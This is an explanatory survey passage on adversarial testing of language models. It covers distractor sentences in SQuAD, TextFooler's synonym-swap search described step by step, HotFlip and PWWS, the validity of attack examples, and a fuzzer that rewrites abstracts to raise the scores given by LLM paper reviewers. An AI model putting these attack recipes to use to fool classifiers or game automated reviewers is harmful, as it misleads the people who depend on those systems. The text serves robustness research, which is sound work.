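Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used the same distractors for both sampling and search. They added a sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage that resembled the question but did not answer it. They made the sentences in four steps:

1. A program changes what the question asks about, using antonyms and similar names or numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
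2. It picks a fake answer of a suitable type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five online workers each correct the statement, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences per question. The AddOneSent test adds one of them at random, while AddSent tries each one and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. The table shows average F1 scores.

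| | 16 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One random sentence | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| Worst of up to five sentences | 36.4 | 79.5 |

About three-quarters of the models' drop appeared without any search, so the main finding doesn't depend on choosing the worst case. Most of the drop for people, however, came from taking the worst of several attempts. Jia and Liang point out that if five groups of people read the same unaltered passage, at least one group might well make a mistake. The added sentence caused only 27% of people's new errors, compared with 97% for the four models the researchers studied most closely.

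AddAny did more damage with a freer search. It looks for any ten words that lower the score, whether or not they make sense, and it cut the average for those four models from 75.7 to 6.7. But the words it found were much less effective against models other than their target. Those that reduced one model's score to 7.6 left the other three at 54 to 61. The grammatical sentences that AddSent chose for the same model transferred much better, reducing its score to 27 and the others' scores to between 33 and 40. The results of a freer search may therefore apply less to other models.

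Training on the failures was less useful than it first appeared. One model's score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after training with similar sentences, but it was only 39.2 when the test used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the passage. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

### A word-substitution search, step by step

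*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. TextFooler needs the classifier's confidence scores but not access to its internal workings.

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It leaves out common function words.
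2. **Propose substitutes.** Starting with the most important word, it finds up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original.
3. **Filter them.** It removes substitutes with a different part of speech, and any that change the embedding of the whole sentence too much.
4. **Query the model.** It tries each remaining substitute in the sentence.
5. **Stop or continue.** If any substitute changes the label, the program keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

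One negative movie review reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an older neural network then classified the review as positive.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short movie reviews from 86% to 11.5% by changing about 17% of the words, or three or four per review. It queried the model 166 times per review on average. When the researchers randomly chose the same share of words to replace and picked substitutes the same way, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from how TextFooler chose which words to replace.

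Earlier searches often relied on access to the model's internals. *HotFlip* (2017) uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each possible one-character change would raise the loss. According to *White-to-Black* (2019), one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the best change. HotFlip then builds up sequences of changes, keeping the most damaging few at each step. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, another synonym method from the same year as TextFooler. PWWS chooses which word to replace first by combining each word's importance with how much its best synonym lowers the model's confidence.

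### Average case and worst case

Suppose each variant of a question has an independent 2% chance of making a model fail. A tester who samples one variant per question will report a failure rate of about 2%. Another tester tries 50 variants of each question and counts the question as failed if any of them fails. That tester will report

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Both figures are correct. The first estimates how often an ordinary user, who words the question once, will get a wrong answer because of the wording, and the second estimates how often someone who can try 50 wordings will find one that makes the model fail. The second figure is the relevant one for a spam filter, since a spammer can keep rewording a message until it gets through. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of questions that a model gets right under every wording, which is what Codex's 6% on GSM-IC measured.

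We can't calculate the average failure rate from the worst-case rate, or the reverse, unless we know how the failures are distributed. If one question in 50 fails under every wording and the rest never fail, both rates are 2%. If every question fails under exactly one of its 50 wordings, the average is 2% but the worst case is 100%.

In practice, a model's failures seem to cluster on particular inputs. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested how well RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, classified the sentiment of movie reviews, using at least 100 variants of each review at each level of severity. With the lightest typos, the model classified an average of 90.1% of variants correctly, and it classified every variant correctly for 35.5% of reviews. If the failures had been independent, it would have done so for only about 0.003% of reviews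 (0.901¹⁰⁰). Many reviews must therefore have been nearly immune to light typos, while others were very sensitive to them.

The same study shows that a more targeted search can miss failures. When the program put typos only in the words that mattered most to the model, average accuracy fell to 71.7%, but the worst-case score rose to 66.3%. The researchers suggest that this method had fewer places to put a typo, so it was less likely to find a damaging one.

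### The validity of adversarial examples

Searching for failures also collects faulty variants, in which the edit has changed the correct answer. Suppose that 2% of the allowed edits are faulty, that the model rightly changes its own answer in half of these cases, and that 1% of the valid edits cause a real error. Out of 10,000 edits, the tester will find about 100 false failures and 98 real ones, so the faulty 2% of edits account for about half of the failures.

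TextFooler can change a sentence's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives an example in which it turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A model could reasonably label the altered review negative. Jin and colleagues had found much better results in their own human checks, where people gave the original and altered movie reviews the same label 92% of the time and a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1. But the researchers had asked whether the sentences were similar, and sentences that differ in a few words can seem similar even if their meanings differ. People gave lower ratings when the later study asked whether the changes preserved the meaning.

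That study then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgments and added a grammar checker, and the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The stricter filters probably rejected some valid edits too, so the size of the drop isn't a reliable measure of how many original successes were faulty. Still, a success rate means little without knowing which filters were used. TextFooler had higher reported success rates than the earlier GeneticAttack, but when both used the same filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often.

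*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that even the stricter version's edits were often ungrammatical changes of word endings that the grammar checker could not detect. A search keeps whatever gets past the filter and fools the model, so it tends to find weaknesses in the filter as well as in the model.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark built from the output of such searches, relied on people to remove bad examples. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) repeats a common summary of that work, that around 90% of the generated texts changed the meaning or divided the annotators. The benchmark's own breakdown shows a lower but still large share. Automatic filters first removed 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to fool other models or changing too many words. Annotators disagreed on 30% to 40% of the remaining examples,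 and another 20% to 30% had a changed label, so people rejected roughly half to two-thirds of the examples they reviewed.

Chen, Gao and colleagues found even lower quality when they hired annotators to check three kinds of attack. Only 20% to 31.5% of the variants were valid. One attack had changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way" and counted the new label as an error. Their solution is to give more weight to light edits, which are more likely to be valid. They score the model at several levels of severity and combine the scores from the heaviest level to the lightest:

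Vₜ = β Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) θₜ

Here θₜ is the score at level t and V₁ = θ₁. With their choice of β = 0.5, the lightest level counts for half the final result and the next lightest for a quarter. In their human evaluation, the amount of change predicted validity better than grammar errors, sentence similarity or perplexity. But it is still a rough guide to validity, since changing "love" to "hate" is a very light edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning.

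La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, object to testing every nearby word swap. A model that passes such a test on "the movie was good" will also handle "the film was nice", but the test doesn't show whether it can handle "an enjoyable thriller". They propose choosing a linguistic rule, such as negation, and requiring that the model perform on average at most a small amount τ worse on the texts the rule produces than it usually does. This is close to sampling from one of the three families, and it allows the correct answer to change.

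For worst-case tests, the best remedy is probably to have people approve the variants first and then search only among the approved ones, as Jia and Liang did in 2017. When they checked 100 of one model's failures by hand, only one of the added sentences conflicted with the correct answer. But people can approve only a few variants per item, so the search is small.

### AORTA

*Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of search to software built on large language models. Its framework, AORTA, divides every method into a goal that defines success, a set of perturbations, constraints on the result, and a search procedure, so the search can be changed without changing the edits. The paper implements 18 methods, which edit both the instructions in a prompt and the text to classify.

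Their own method is a version of beam search. TextFooler commits to one substitute at a time, whereas a beam search keeps several partly edited texts and develops the most promising ones. Their version also varies how many texts it keeps and can return to an earlier one. It succeeded 86% of the time on average across five models and three datasets. PWWS, the best older method, succeeded on 79% of financial texts, 55% of news articles and 70% of movie reviews.

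CheckList's perturbations succeeded only 12% of the time, which the paper presents as a limitation of existing methods. It is one if the goal is to find as many failures as possible. But Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList to test particular abilities, so the low rate could equally mean that the models handled those changes well. The 86% figure also depends on whether the edits are valid. In the paper's main example, replacing "want" with "hope" and "debates" with "discussions" changed ChatGPT's reading of a financial text from negative to positive. "Hope" is arguably a little more positive than "want", but not enough to justify a confident reversal.

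### Automated paper reviewers

In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare sampling and search on language models that review scientific papers. They rewrote only the abstracts with six strategies, including more complex wording, extra detail, exaggerated claims and appeals to social values. The reviewing systems ran without random sampling.

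When each strategy used one fixed prompt, the rewrites lowered more papers' scores than they raised in 36 of 42 combinations of strategy and reviewer. The researchers then tried up to ten versions of each strategy on 93 papers with three of the reviewers. Of the papers whose scores at least one version could raise, the fixed prompt had failed to raise between 53% and 76%, depending on the strategy and reviewer.

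This usefully shows that many rewrites can succeed even when the average effect is harmless. The study's other measure of missed cases, that the fixed prompt missed about 90% of the successful rewrites, is less informative because one attempt out of about ten would miss roughly that share even if all the attempts were equally good.

The researchers also built a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters inputs in search of unexpected behavior. It picks a strategy, rewrites the abstract, and submits the paper for a score. If the score rises, it builds on that strategy; otherwise, it tries another. At the end, it keeps the highest-scoring version. With more than one attempt per paper, it beat all three alternatives in the study, including a search over ordinary paraphrases. Choosing strategies at random worked almost as well, so making many varied attempts seems to matter more than choosing strategies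 well.

The worst case is a realistic concern here, because an author with access to the reviewing system could try ten abstracts and submit the one that scores highest. Still, some of the rewrites may deserve a different score, since a reviewer has good reason to mark down an exaggerated claim. In a blind check, 88.9% of responses agreed that the core content was the same, but the check covered only six pairs of abstracts.

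Chen, Zeng and colleagues also found that rewriting tended to raise low initial scores and lower high ones. With Qwen3-32B, complex wording produced 29 percentage points more gains than losses among low-scoring papers, and 16 points more losses than gains among high-scoring ones. Regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern. The researchers argue that it can't, because they had removed the randomness from the reviews, but a score can also depend on accidents of wording. A paper whose original abstract happened to get an unusually low score would tend to improve after any rewrite. Comparing these strategies with a neutral paraphrase, separately for high- and low-scoring papers, would show how large this effect is.

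### When the answer should change but doesn't

Most adversarial searches look for oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer though nothing relevant has changed. Jia and Liang say their distractors expose the opposite weakness, which they call overstability. The models treated a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC, even though the difference mattered.

Contrast sets test for this directly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that experts make small edits to test items, usually ones that change the correct answer. Changing "had used 12 of them" to "had 12 of them left" in the clinic question would be one such edit. Because the edits are made by hand and don't depend on any model's output, a contrast set gives a sample of failures rather than the worst case.

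Making a model less sensitive can make overstability worse. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) show this with image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered images in ways that changed what people saw, but so slightly that models with guaranteed robustness had to keep their original answers. The guarantee therefore forced the models to be wrong. The same applies to text. If a one-word edit can never change a model's answer, the model must give the same count whether a clinic used 12 doses or 21, so it is wrong in at least one case.

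A search can also look for overstability. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* describes an experiment that replaced words with antonyms while keeping the sentence's embedding as similar as possible. The experiment targeted the kind of embedding model that TextFooler uses as a filter.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for both weaknesses. They edited each of 50 LeetCode programming problems up to ten times in a row, in three separate ways: deleting a tenth of the text at each step, swapping a crucial word (such as "maximum" for "minimum"), and replacing an ordinary word with obscure jargon. They ran the 11,853 programs the models wrote on the tests for the original problems, so a pass suggests that the model solved the original problem instead of the edited one.

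| | Passed the original tests, function name kept | Passed the original tests, function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Crucial word swapped | 46% | 34% |
| Jargon added | 56% | 46% |

After a word swap that should have changed the program, 46% of the programs still passed the old tests. This was partly because the name of the function the model had to write often describes the original task. Hiding the name lowered the pass rate in all three groups. Models with extra training in reasoning were no more responsive to the edits. They passed the old tests 4 percentage points more often after jargon edits, and the difference after word swaps was not significant.

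The remaining 54% did not necessarily solve the new problem. Ismailov and Asanova had no tests for the altered problems, so broken programs also counted as having adapted, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems even before the edits. On the other hand, some edits may have left the original solution correct. Keeping the function name also made some prompts contradictory, since the name can refer to a maximum while the text describes a minimum, and it isn't obvious which one the model should follow.

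The deletion result is harder still to interpret. The paper describes it as robustness to losing 90% of the prompt, but also reports that each step removed 10% of the remaining text. Ten such steps would leave about 35% of the text (0.9¹⁰), as well as the starter code. A model that recognizes a well-known problem from what is left may be giving the user what they want. This would be a failure only if the deleted text had contained a requirement that the well-known problem lacks, and none of the deletions tested that.
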